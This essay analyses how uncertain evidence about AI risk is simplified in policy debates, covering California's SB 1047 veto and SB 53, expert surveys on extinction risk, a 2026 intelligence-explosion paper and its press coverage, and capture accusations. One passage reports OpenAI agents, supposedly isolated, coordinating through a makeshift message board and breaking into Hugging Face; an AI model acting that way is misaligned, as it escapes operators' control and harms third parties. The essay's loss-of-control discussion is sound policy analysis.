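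Casado writes that the discussion of marginal risks still consists largely of "research questions and hypotheticals", and says that a group of respected experts, whom he does not name in the text, has clearly stated this. He probably means Bommasani and colleagues, since he had shared a stage a few days earlier with Dawn Song, one of their co-authors. If so, he left out that they expected riskier models and supported more transparency. He adds that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", and mentions cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors. Those are benefits of particular systems, and are not evidence of whether a language model could help someone make a weapon.

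Casado's better argument is his list of false alarms. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but companies later released far more powerful models with little visible effect on security. People had also feared that deepfakes would distort the 2024 presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful example. These failed warnings are a fair reason to trust the next one less, but a weaker reason to doubt warnings about abilities that earlier models did not have.

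| Text | Claim about the evidence | Which AI it concerns | Documented link to an earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, February | Research is insufficient to characterise the added risk | Open models, mostly current ones | None relevant here |
| Lofgren's letter to Wiener, August 7 | There is little scientific evidence of harm | Advanced models | Footnote to Kapoor and colleagues |
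| Lofgren and Eshoo, August 19 | There is no evidentiary basis for so restrictive a law at this time | Highly capable models | Cites the August 15 letter and other research |
| Bommasani and colleagues, September 24 | Understanding is limited, and riskier models are likely soon | Current and future models | Seven authors in common with Kapoor and colleagues |
| Newsom, September 29 | Regulation needs empirical evidence but should not wait for a catastrophe | Large and small models | None, though one phrase matches Lofgren's |
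| Casado, December | Marginal risks remain hypothetical, and AI appears very safe | AI in general | Unnamed experts |

The claim became simpler at some steps and more qualified at others. Lofgren removed most of the researchers' qualifications in a single sentence. Bommasani and colleagues put some of them back, as did Newsom, and Casado then went further than anyone in Congress had. Only one of these steps has a footnote leading back to the February paper. One can show that the paper's doubt reached Newsom's office, but not that it was the deciding reason for the veto.

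### The dispute over undisclosed industry ties

In 2025, Casper and colleagues accused Bommasani's group of failing to disclose conflicts of interest in an article that gave only university or research-institute affiliations. They said five of the seventeen authors also had ties to companies that regulation might affect. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta, and the other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together.ai), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale), and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl.).

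These jobs were hardly secret. Kapoor and colleagues had listed Pineau under Meta in February, though the September article listed her under McGill University. Casper and colleagues' phrase "conveniently hidden" therefore seems too strong. But the omission mattered, because the article was political advice, published while Newsom was deciding on the bill. A member of his staff who saw seventeen academic affiliations would have had no reason to search for company posts. Meta had lobbied against SB 1047, and its head of AI research was recommending a higher standard of evidence for such laws.

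In October 2024 the group added a disclaimer to the article, stating that several authors had affiliations not listed there and that the piece gave their personal views. Casper and colleagues point out that it named neither those authors nor the companies. The disclaimer came before their paper, so it was not a reply to it, but the two groups were evidently in contact, since Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and Song for discussions. In July 2025 an enlarged version of Bommasani's group published a longer article with a fuller statement of interests. For instance, it listed Li at World Labs and Stoica as executive chairman of Databricks and Anyscale. It also disclosed that Sanjeev Arora, whom Casper and colleagues had not named, worked part-time at Meta, although he may have taken the job after 2024.

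A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument, and this one holds up reasonably well. Twelve of the authors faced no such accusation, and the article supported transparency about advanced models, which would burden the companies in question. The longer article went further. It warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to prevent action, and it recommended that policymakers require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. The two sides had largely come to agree on mandatory disclosure.

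### The working group and SB 53

California kept working on rules for AI after the veto. Crouse (2024), in *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, notes that Newsom's office announced other measures at the same time, including a plan for Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to help the state develop these rules. Newsom thus turned to one of the seventeen authors for advice. Their working group, whose other members included Bommasani, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

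The working group defined evidence much more broadly than Lofgren had. It said good policy can rest on modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as on observed harms. It argued, for example, that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. AI is a harder case because researchers have no trusted theory of future models, but under this definition a legislature could still act on test results before anyone had been hurt. The group also reported that evidence of AI helping novices with weapons had grown in the few months since its March draft.

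The report discussed tobacco and fossil fuels as industries whose own researchers had understood a danger better than the public did. The group used this history to argue for disclosure and for outside checks on companies' claims. This use of the comparison is more careful than treating AI companies as liars, because it assumes only that companies know things about their products that others do not, which is true of AI developers. The group recommended transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, independent evaluation and a system for reporting incidents, but did not endorse any particular bill.

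Wiener then expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to include many of these recommendations, and the law's opening section refers to the working group. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model they release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

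SB 53 omits the most restrictive parts of SB 1047. It does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and it does not require developers to be able to shut models down or to hire outside auditors. In effect, California kept the process rules and dropped the substantive one, roughly as Casper and colleagues had proposed for when evidence is limited.

One of Newsom's main objections in 2024, to thresholds based on a model's cost and the computation used to train it, had much less effect on the new law. SB 53 still uses computation, adds the size of the company, and has a state agency recommend updates each year. Like SB 1047, it would not cover a small, specialised model of the kind he had warned about.

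The veto delayed regulation in California by about a year, since SB 1047 would have begun to apply in 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Nobody can say how much of that delay was due to doubts about the evidence. Newsom gave other reasons, and Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) describes fierce opposition from companies including OpenAI and Meta. Some members of Congress had also told him to leave regulation to the federal government. MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, describes a letter asking those members to pass national versions of the provisions they had praised, such as whistleblower protection.

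Whether the year's delay improved the law depends on what one thinks the law should require. Someone who fears a mistaken rule that would be hard to repeal will prefer SB 53, which the working group gave a firmer basis than SB 1047 had. Someone who thinks developers should answer for catastrophic harm before it happens will conclude that the doubt both delayed and weakened the law. The working group did produce some of the analysis Newsom had asked for, so the state learned something by waiting.

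But much of what SB 53 requires was never in doubt. In August 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo praised public reporting and supported whistleblower protections, neither of which needs proof that AI is dangerous. Wiener had put these measures in the same bill as a duty that his critics would not accept. The critics asked for the whole bill to be defeated, and the governor could not veto the duty alone, because a California governor can strike individual items only from spending bills. Objections to the duty therefore also delayed the reporting and whistleblower rules.

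## Warnings, open letters and expert surveys used to argue for action

Opponents of SB 1047 took a finding that nobody had measured a risk and claimed there was little sign of one. People who want stronger rules also simplify uncertain findings, usually by quoting a survey number without the question's wording or a forecast without its conditions. Their opponents often reply by asking what the people giving the warning stand to gain.

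### What AI researchers answered about extinction

The most quoted numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 participants and mostly repeated the earlier questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that a majority of participants put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 5% or more. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, put it at 10% or more.

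The survey had four questions about such outcomes, and each participant answered two of them. One question asked people to divide 100% among five long-run results of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other three asked directly about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general, by AI advances within 100 years, or by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control, even though a catastrophe caused by loss of control cannot be more likely than one caused by AI in any way. Different people answered these two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism made the danger easier to imagine.

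Wording affected the survey's forecasts of timing even more. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. If two descriptions of nearly the same event can produce dates 69 years apart, a difference of a few percentage points in a risk estimate should not matter much.

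The choice of average also matters. For the question about the next 100 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Five answers of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 54% would produce the same two figures, because one high answer raises the mean without changing the median. Supporters of strong rules can quote the mean, and opponents can quote the median. Both figures summarize what respondents believe and do not measure the danger itself.

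About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. If half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance of disaster, at least 7.5% of everyone invited holds that view, and the survey alone cannot show what the rest think. A low response rate skews the result only if worried researchers were more or less likely than others to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that people underrate it because they misunderstand its methods. But other samples have given lower numbers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a different group's 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 2% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome.

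As with Field's smaller survey, both sides can quote the 2023 results accurately. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of them still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Some well-known quotations of the surveys are less careful. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that half of more than 700 surveyed academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had given at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment. They kept the mention of disempowerment, which many people drop, but the figure came from the 2022 question about loss of control, which only 162 people had answered. The median for the question about AI advances in general was 5%. AI Impacts had chosen respondents who had published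 at major machine-learning conferences, and many did not work for a leading company. In January 2024, New Scientist reported the next edition under the headline claim that scientists put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5%. The headline omitted disempowerment and presented the median of a very wide range of answers as a shared finding.

The surveys support a more modest claim, that serious concern about AI is common among people who publish in the field. This is a good answer to anyone who tells a legislature that only science-fiction fans worry about extinction. But it doesn't address the objection from Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction, however many experts try.

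### What a signature attests

Campaigners also cite public statements. The best known is the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

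The statement gave no probability, date, mechanism or policy, which helps to explain how it attracted so many signatures. Researchers who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could both sign it. Readers therefore cannot tell how far the signatories agree, which is the problem that led Carlsmith to give a number. Anyone who cites the statement in support of a particular bill also claims more than the signatories agreed to. For example, OpenAI's chief executive signed it in 2023, and his company opposed SB 1047 in 2024. He could consistently have believed that the risk was a global priority and that the bill was a bad way to reduce it.

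Readers of an open letter also can't see how many people declined to sign it, whereas a survey organiser knows how many people received the questions and how many gave a low answer. Signatures are not independent evidence if the same few arguments persuaded all the signatories. A thousand signatures can show that a concern is respectable, but they add little to the arguments for it.

Signing a research paper commits a person to more than signing an open letter, because the paper gives reasons that others can check. In September 2026 Hinton, Bengio and twenty others published a warning in this form, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The others included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Journalists often call Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun the "godfathers" of modern AI, and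 HotNews.ro reported in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* that LeCun did not take part. Readers can conclude little from his absence unless they know whether anyone invited him.

Papers also list their authors' affiliations. In *The window for action may close*, an article for The Next Web, Stan (2026) says that everyone who wrote the paper did so in a personal capacity, so readers should not take Pachocki's name as OpenAI's endorsement. The paper lists Dawn Song only under the University of California, Berkeley, although Stan notes a Wall Street Journal report that she is also Meta's vice president of AI research. Casper and colleagues objected when an article urging a high standard of evidence listed Meta's Joelle Pineau only under her university. Anyone who accepts that objection should want Song's company post listed too, even though she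 was supporting a warning.

### The September 2026 paper and its own doubts

Chan and colleagues define an "intelligence explosion" as AI systems speeding up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. They focus on software improvements because a company can use a better AI system in its own research almost immediately, while new chips take years. They describe the evidence that this could happen as "preliminary and sometimes mixed".

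Their best-known number comes from a short calculation in which the quality of AI software, *A*, increases at the rate *A*^(1−β)*E*^λ, where *E* is the amount of research labour. Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, so the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

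Averages from earlier estimates for three areas of AI research give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

This result requires full automation, an *r* that stays at the estimated level, and no other bottleneck. The estimates of *r* are also very uncertain. Their central values range from about 1.2 to 1.9, but a note at the end of the paper gives their 90% credible intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability. Two of the three extend below 1, one as far as 0.38. If λ were 0.90 instead of 1.40, *r* would be about 0.89, which is inside both of those intervals. The same nine doublings would then take more than four and a half years, and progress at the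 end would be about half as fast as today.

Chan and colleagues explain why the estimates could be wrong in either direction. Researchers based them on a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress they credit to better software may have come from more computing, which would make *r* look too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make *r* look too low.

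The paper also discusses other obstacles. Nobody knows whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, but if they do, a software-driven explosion is not possible. Training runs can take three months or longer, and there is no direct evidence of how much this would limit the pace of progress. Some tasks may be hard to automate.

Similarly, the paper's claim that one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers assumes that AI systems that good will need no more computing power than today's less capable systems. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text, a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

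The forecast that received the most attention was that AI systems could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues attribute it to "some tentative extrapolations". The length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months until 2024, and has doubled about every three months since. Going from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take three months requires about six doublings. They would take a year and a half at the recent rate and three and a half years at the older one, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the recent trend lasts.

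The paper also relies on past events. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The July incident is strong evidence that AI agents can act outside their operators' limits, but it doesn't show whether automated research would accelerate tenfold.

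Given this doubt, Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare in advance because an explosion is plausible enough and would leave very little time to respond. They do not claim that it is likely. They first recommend that governments gather better information, for example by requiring companies to report how much of their research AI systems do, which would help to settle whether *r* is above 1. They also ask policymakers to consider limits on how fast capabilities may increase. Such limits would be much harder to justify than a reporting rule when the interval for *r* runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

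### How the warning became shorter

The paper's own abstract already shortens the description of the evidence, keeping "preliminary" but omitting "mixed". It also states that AI systems are "on track" to automate most AI research within a few years. In the body, Chan and colleagues make the weaker claim that people should expect much more automation and take full automation seriously. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from GovAI, where Chan works, also keeps "preliminary" and omits "mixed". Officials who read only a summary will therefore think the evidence is more uniform than the researchers do.

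News reports varied considerably in how certain they made the paper's claims sound, sometimes within one article. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) wrote for Axios that an intelligence explosion was "far from certain" and listed the main obstacles. But he also wrote that, according to the paper, AI models that can automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion, although the paper's word is "could". Both sentences are short enough to quote alone, so a campaigner and a skeptic could each quote Axios accurately to support their own position.

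Stan kept the words "some tentative extrapolations" in front of the 2028 forecast. Like Olson, she did not mention the assumption about running costs when she reported that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of researchers.

In South Korea, an iNews24 article by 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, presented the forecast as the researchers' own view that AI could automate most months-long projects within two years. The article kept the word "could", but it attributed some forecasters' tentative extrapolations to 22 named scientists as their judgment, and it added the word "most". The Seoul Shinmun went further in its headline for 최 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망*, which means roughly that if an intelligence explosion comes, humanity perishes. The article's first sentence restores the condition that this would happen only in an extreme case. In the paper, extinction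 is the most extreme of a range of outcomes that might follow if people lost control of AI systems.

The five-week figure lost its conditions in a similar way. The headline of 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says that a year of today's progress may take only five weeks in future. The article explains only in the body that this assumes full automation and similar returns to research.

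These journalists may not have been campaigning for anything. Headlines are too short to include a credible interval, and "may take five weeks" is more interesting than "may accelerate or slow down". But most of the changes made the danger sound nearer or more certain. A similar omission in Lofgren's sentence about "little scientific evidence of harm" made a danger sound smaller. A legislator given either kind of summary can ask for the range and the assumptions behind it.

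### Whose interests the warnings serve

Critics often say these warnings benefit the companies that issue them. They may mean that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that it leads to rules that burden rivals, or that companies' safety work helps them avoid oversight, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The charge of distraction rests on legislators' limited time. A committee that spends a year on hypothetical superintelligence may neglect discrimination or fraud, and may turn for advice to the companies building the technology. Lofgren made part of this complaint about SB 1047. However, the AI Now Institute, a research group that is very critical of the industry, notes in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 hard, even though the bill covered a very narrow class of models. If distraction were the industry's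 main strategy, one would expect companies to welcome laws about catastrophic risk as a harmless substitute for other rules.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by AIAL, an Irish research group that studies AI accountability, also suggests that warnings are not the industry's usual argument. The group found 249 cases that fitted its patterns of capture in 100 articles published around four policy events. Among the most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. People who worry about extinction do not necessarily ignore other harms. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, more than half of the respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about each of at least six of eleven scenarios, which included AI-driven misinformation. Experiments on readers have so far found little sign that warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms, although the effect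 on legislators' time may be different.

The accusation about rivals became a public quarrel in October 2025, after Clark published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that he described himself in the essay as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, and 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

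Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Anthropic's chief executive replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company would prefer a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

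The exemption is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic wants costly rules because small competitors cannot afford them. Amodei slightly overstates the exemption, because some of the law's duties apply to any developer that trains a sufficiently large model. A more careful critic could argue that Anthropic can bear the costs more easily than a company that has just passed the threshold, or that a law for large companies may later be extended to small ones. These effects would harm competition whether or not Anthropic intended them, and researchers could look for them by comparing compliance costs. To show intent, a critic would need evidence like the tobacco companies' internal papers, and Sacks offered none in his post.

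The argument resumed in August 2026 on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not addressed it. A second-hand remark is weak evidence, and even if Amodei made it, it would show great confidence in his company more than a plan to use regulation against its rivals.

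Sacks also made an argument that does not depend on Amodei's motives. He predicted that a regulatory agency, his "DMV for AI", would make new models wait in long queues for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. Amodei had already written on X that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Kahn sided mostly with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about an industry in which each new product might wait for a licence. It therefore matters whether a rule requires companies to report on their models or to get approval for them.

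*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) presents a more academic form of the accusation about avoiding oversight. It adapts a framework that the legal scholar Tim Wu developed in 2003 to explain how file-sharing software helped people get around copyright law. The paper distinguishes technologies that help a company avoid existing rules from those that help it influence future ones. End-to-end encryption, an example of avoidance, protects users' messages and also spares the company the expense of handing them over to investigators, because the company cannot read them.

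A company that designs safety tests can influence future rules because it becomes the authority on what counts as safe. It can also offer, as an alternative to a law, voluntary promises to add safeguards if a test finds a dangerous capability. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047, in which he said the "nascency" of the science of evaluations was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI had asked the government to concentrate on developing "nascent" evaluation practices. So companies that warn about AI also cite scientific uncertainty when they want to limit a rule, and Lofgren did the same when she pointed to the lack of standard tests.

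Yew and Judge's argument is about what these technologies can do for a company, which makes it easier to defend than Sacks's claim about a strategy. They do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people. But showing that safety testing can help a company avoid regulation does not show that the company tests for that reason. Amodei's position also has an innocent explanation, since Casper and colleagues, who are not allies of the industry, agree that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule.

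The last two accusations are in tension. Sacks says Anthropic talks about safety to get more regulation, while Yew and Judge say companies can use safety work to get less. One company could do both on different bills, so a fair critic would say in advance which provisions a self-interested company would favour, and then check. Most people would not expect such a company to favour an exemption for small competitors.

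### Why a motive does not settle the question

If a critic proved that a company warns about AI only for profit, a legislator would have a reason to ignore the company's warnings, but not to conclude that AI is safe. Suppose she puts the chance of a serious danger at 20%, and an impartial expert would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Hearing the expert's warning should raise her estimate to 50%. If the company would give the same warning 90% of the time in either case, its warning is not evidence either way, and her estimate should stay at 20%. If she had already raised it to 50% because she trusted the company, she should lower it back to 20%, but no further.

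The same reasoning applies to people who express doubt. If an investor would call AI safe whether or not it was, his reassurance should also leave a legislator's estimate at 20%. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and people who invest in technology often gain from light regulation. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, an investor who defended Anthropic in the same dispute, belonged to a firm that had put money into the company. A legislator who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests should discount the statements of Sacks and Hoffman for the same reason, and she will then have to look at the evidence.

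Readers who distrust OpenAI can repeat the five-week calculation with different values of λ, and the company's interests don't affect the result. They cannot recalculate Anthropic's figure for code written by AI, or its report that AI systems completed 26% of its research work under light supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. A company might overstate such figures to impress investors, or understate them to avoid regulators' attention. Chan and colleagues want companies to report them in a standard form to governments and independent auditors, which would give believers and skeptics numbers that depend less on the company's word.

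## What counts of comments, testimony and news reports show

Lofgren's letter and Sacks's post show that people use doubt and suspicion about warnings for political purposes, but individual examples cannot show how common this is. Several groups of researchers have collected and categorized large sets of comments, testimony or news reports. Their results suggest that companies and their allies seldom base their public arguments on disputed science and talk far more about innovation, the burden of rules and competition between countries. This evidence is indirect because none of the researchers set out to measure scientific doubt.

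### What businesses and others cite to federal agencies

US agencies keep the comments they receive on each proposed rule or request for information in a public file called a docket. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments from AI dockets that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They discarded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals, and removed near-identical letters from organised campaigns. That left 2,664 comments. Businesses sent 709 of these, more than any other group. The sample is therefore a good guide to how organisations argue at length and a poor one to what the public thinks. (The paper describes 40 dockets, although one of its statistical models lists 26 for the same 2,664 comments.)

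Commenters have good reason to supply evidence. In a 2021 memorandum, President Biden told agencies to make decisions "guided by the best available science and data". President Trump withdrew the memorandum in 2025, but he too ordered agencies to rely on science, which he said should be reproducible and transparent. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, in which respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

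Tran and colleagues used an AI model to extract the citations from each comment, and about four in five of its extractions matched those of human readers. Of 26,540 citations, 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government sources and 6% to laws and other legal sources. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Individuals cited fewer than businesses did. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses.

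These results count against the theory of information capture, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in 2010. It holds that well-resourced companies gain an advantage over regulators by submitting large amounts of technical information. If companies were doing this in AI dockets, they would probably cite more research than other commenters, but they cite less. Tran and colleagues therefore find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. They add that companies have a large advantage in lobbying, in the media and in testimony to Congress, none of which the study measured.

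Comparing comments of equal length is useful for studying how different groups write, but it is an odd way to test a theory about volume. In the statistical model, a comment twice as long contains about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business could match the number of citations in a university's typical comment by writing twice as much. Still, the totals do not support the theory. Businesses sent the most comments but cited 748 research works, compared with 1,302 for civil society groups and 1,146 for universities.

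A stronger objection is that a company can supply technical information without citing anything. An engineer may spend ten pages explaining how her company tests its models and give no references, because the company is the source. Tran and colleagues also left out reports that commenters attached as separate files, since they wanted to study what people cite when they address a regulator directly. Their results therefore show that businesses do not overwhelm agencies with references, but businesses may still supply a lot of information.

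Trade associations complicate the comparison further, because they often speak for businesses. They cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as individual companies did, and government sources 2.3 times as often, but they cited research no more often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make their case informally and their associations add the legal argument. Counting companies and their associations together as "industry" therefore narrows the gap between industry and everyone else, except in the use of research.

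Tran and colleagues also see a conflict between how little businesses cite and how often the AI industry calls for evidence-based policy. They suggest that these calls may be a way to delay regulation, but they did not check whether the companies making them are the same ones that cite little. A company could also reply that whoever proposes a rule bears the burden of proof. That reply is fair if the company is arguing that nobody has demonstrated a danger, but weak if it is arguing that a rule would be ruinously expensive, because the company knows its own costs best.

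Commenters of every kind rely heavily on preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Preprints made up about 42% of citations to research, ranging from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society groups. After allowing for differences between individual organisations, however, Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later passed peer review. An agency that refused to consider unreviewed work would exclude much of the newest AI research cited by both supporters and opponents of regulation.

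More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of the 779 made more than half of all such citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Universities had the highest rate of self-citation, at 40% of the research works they mentioned, compared with 16% for businesses. However, 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, compared with 38% for universities. That figure comes from only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues offer it as a lead for later research. An official can reasonably treat a company's unreviewed study of its own product with more caution than a published one, but should also notice when a campaign group mostly cites itself.

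### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Tran and colleagues interpret these differences using roles that Roger Pielke Jr. described in 2007 for experts who inform political decisions. An issue advocate supports a particular policy and offers evidence that narrows the choice toward it. A science arbiter answers factual questions. An honest broker offers evidence that keeps a range of policies open. Suppose an agency is considering whether to restrict open models. An issue advocate might send it studies of misuse and ask for a ban. A science arbiter would report how much the models helped novices in tests. An honest broker would present a ban, a reporting rule and simple monitoring as options, with the evidence for each.

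Tran and colleagues call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cite many sources of every kind. They compare universities and government bodies to science arbiters because these institutions mostly cite the kind of knowledge they produce. They say there is "clear evidence" that businesses act as issue advocates.

This goes further than their data allow because, as they acknowledge, they did not record which policy each comment favoured or what each citation was meant to prove. A campaign group that cites fifty sources in support of one ban is still an issue advocate, while a company that cites nothing but sets out four possible rules, with the drawbacks of each, is closer to an honest broker. Counting citations would also have credited Lofgren with supporting her statement about "little scientific evidence of harm" with research, although the statement went well beyond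 the paper in her footnote.

Researchers who have looked at what people wanted, as well as what they cited, have found advocacy on all sides. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied responses to the White House's request for ideas on a national AI Action Plan. Companies broadly supported American leadership in AI and light regulation, although they disagreed with one another on many other points. Civil society groups emphasised reducing risks, trust and accountability. These are reasonable aims, but groups that promote them are also advocates, even if they draw on a wide range of sources.

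Two other studies that Tran and colleagues cite show why it is useful to record positions. One compared comments to the Food and Drug Administration on tobacco rules and found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had not passed peer review or whose authors had conflicts of interest. The other examined the research that congressional committees and think tanks cite, and found that only 5% of the papers were cited by both Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned groups. If AI policy follows the same pattern, two legislators who ask for evidence could each receive a long list of genuine studies, with almost none on both lists.

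The mix of commenters also depends on how a government asks for comments. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares consultations on AI in three countries and finds that the mix of respondents varied considerably, partly because the governments publicised their requests differently. In Australia, 36% of the respondents were individuals and about 24% were companies. A government that mainly notifies trade associations will receive more of their arguments, so a count of the arguments it receives partly reflects whom it notified.

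A count of comments also doesn't show what officials do with them. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Tran and colleagues report that he found that when an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court. An official may therefore discuss a study at length to show that the agency considered it, then do what the agency had already planned.

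### Arguments in news reports

AIAL comes closer to counting arguments than Tran and colleagues do. Its 27 "mechanisms" of regulatory capture include lobbying, political donations, hiring former officials and ignoring existing law. The group separately recorded the arguments in each news article that, in its judgment, served to justify capture.

Of the 100 articles in the sample, 25 came from a private discussion forum, where researchers had shared them in a collection built specifically from articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports, which AIAL sampled from 181 relevant reports published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. AIAL found lobbying in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports.

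Forty-nine of the articles contained at least one argument that AIAL thought served to justify capture, and the group sorted these arguments into 11 recurring types. The most common was the claim that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in an "AI race", came third, ahead of appeals to competitiveness, which appeared in 12. Seven articles contained complaints that rules were unclear or differed from place to place. An article could contain several of these arguments, so adding the figures together could count the same article more than once.

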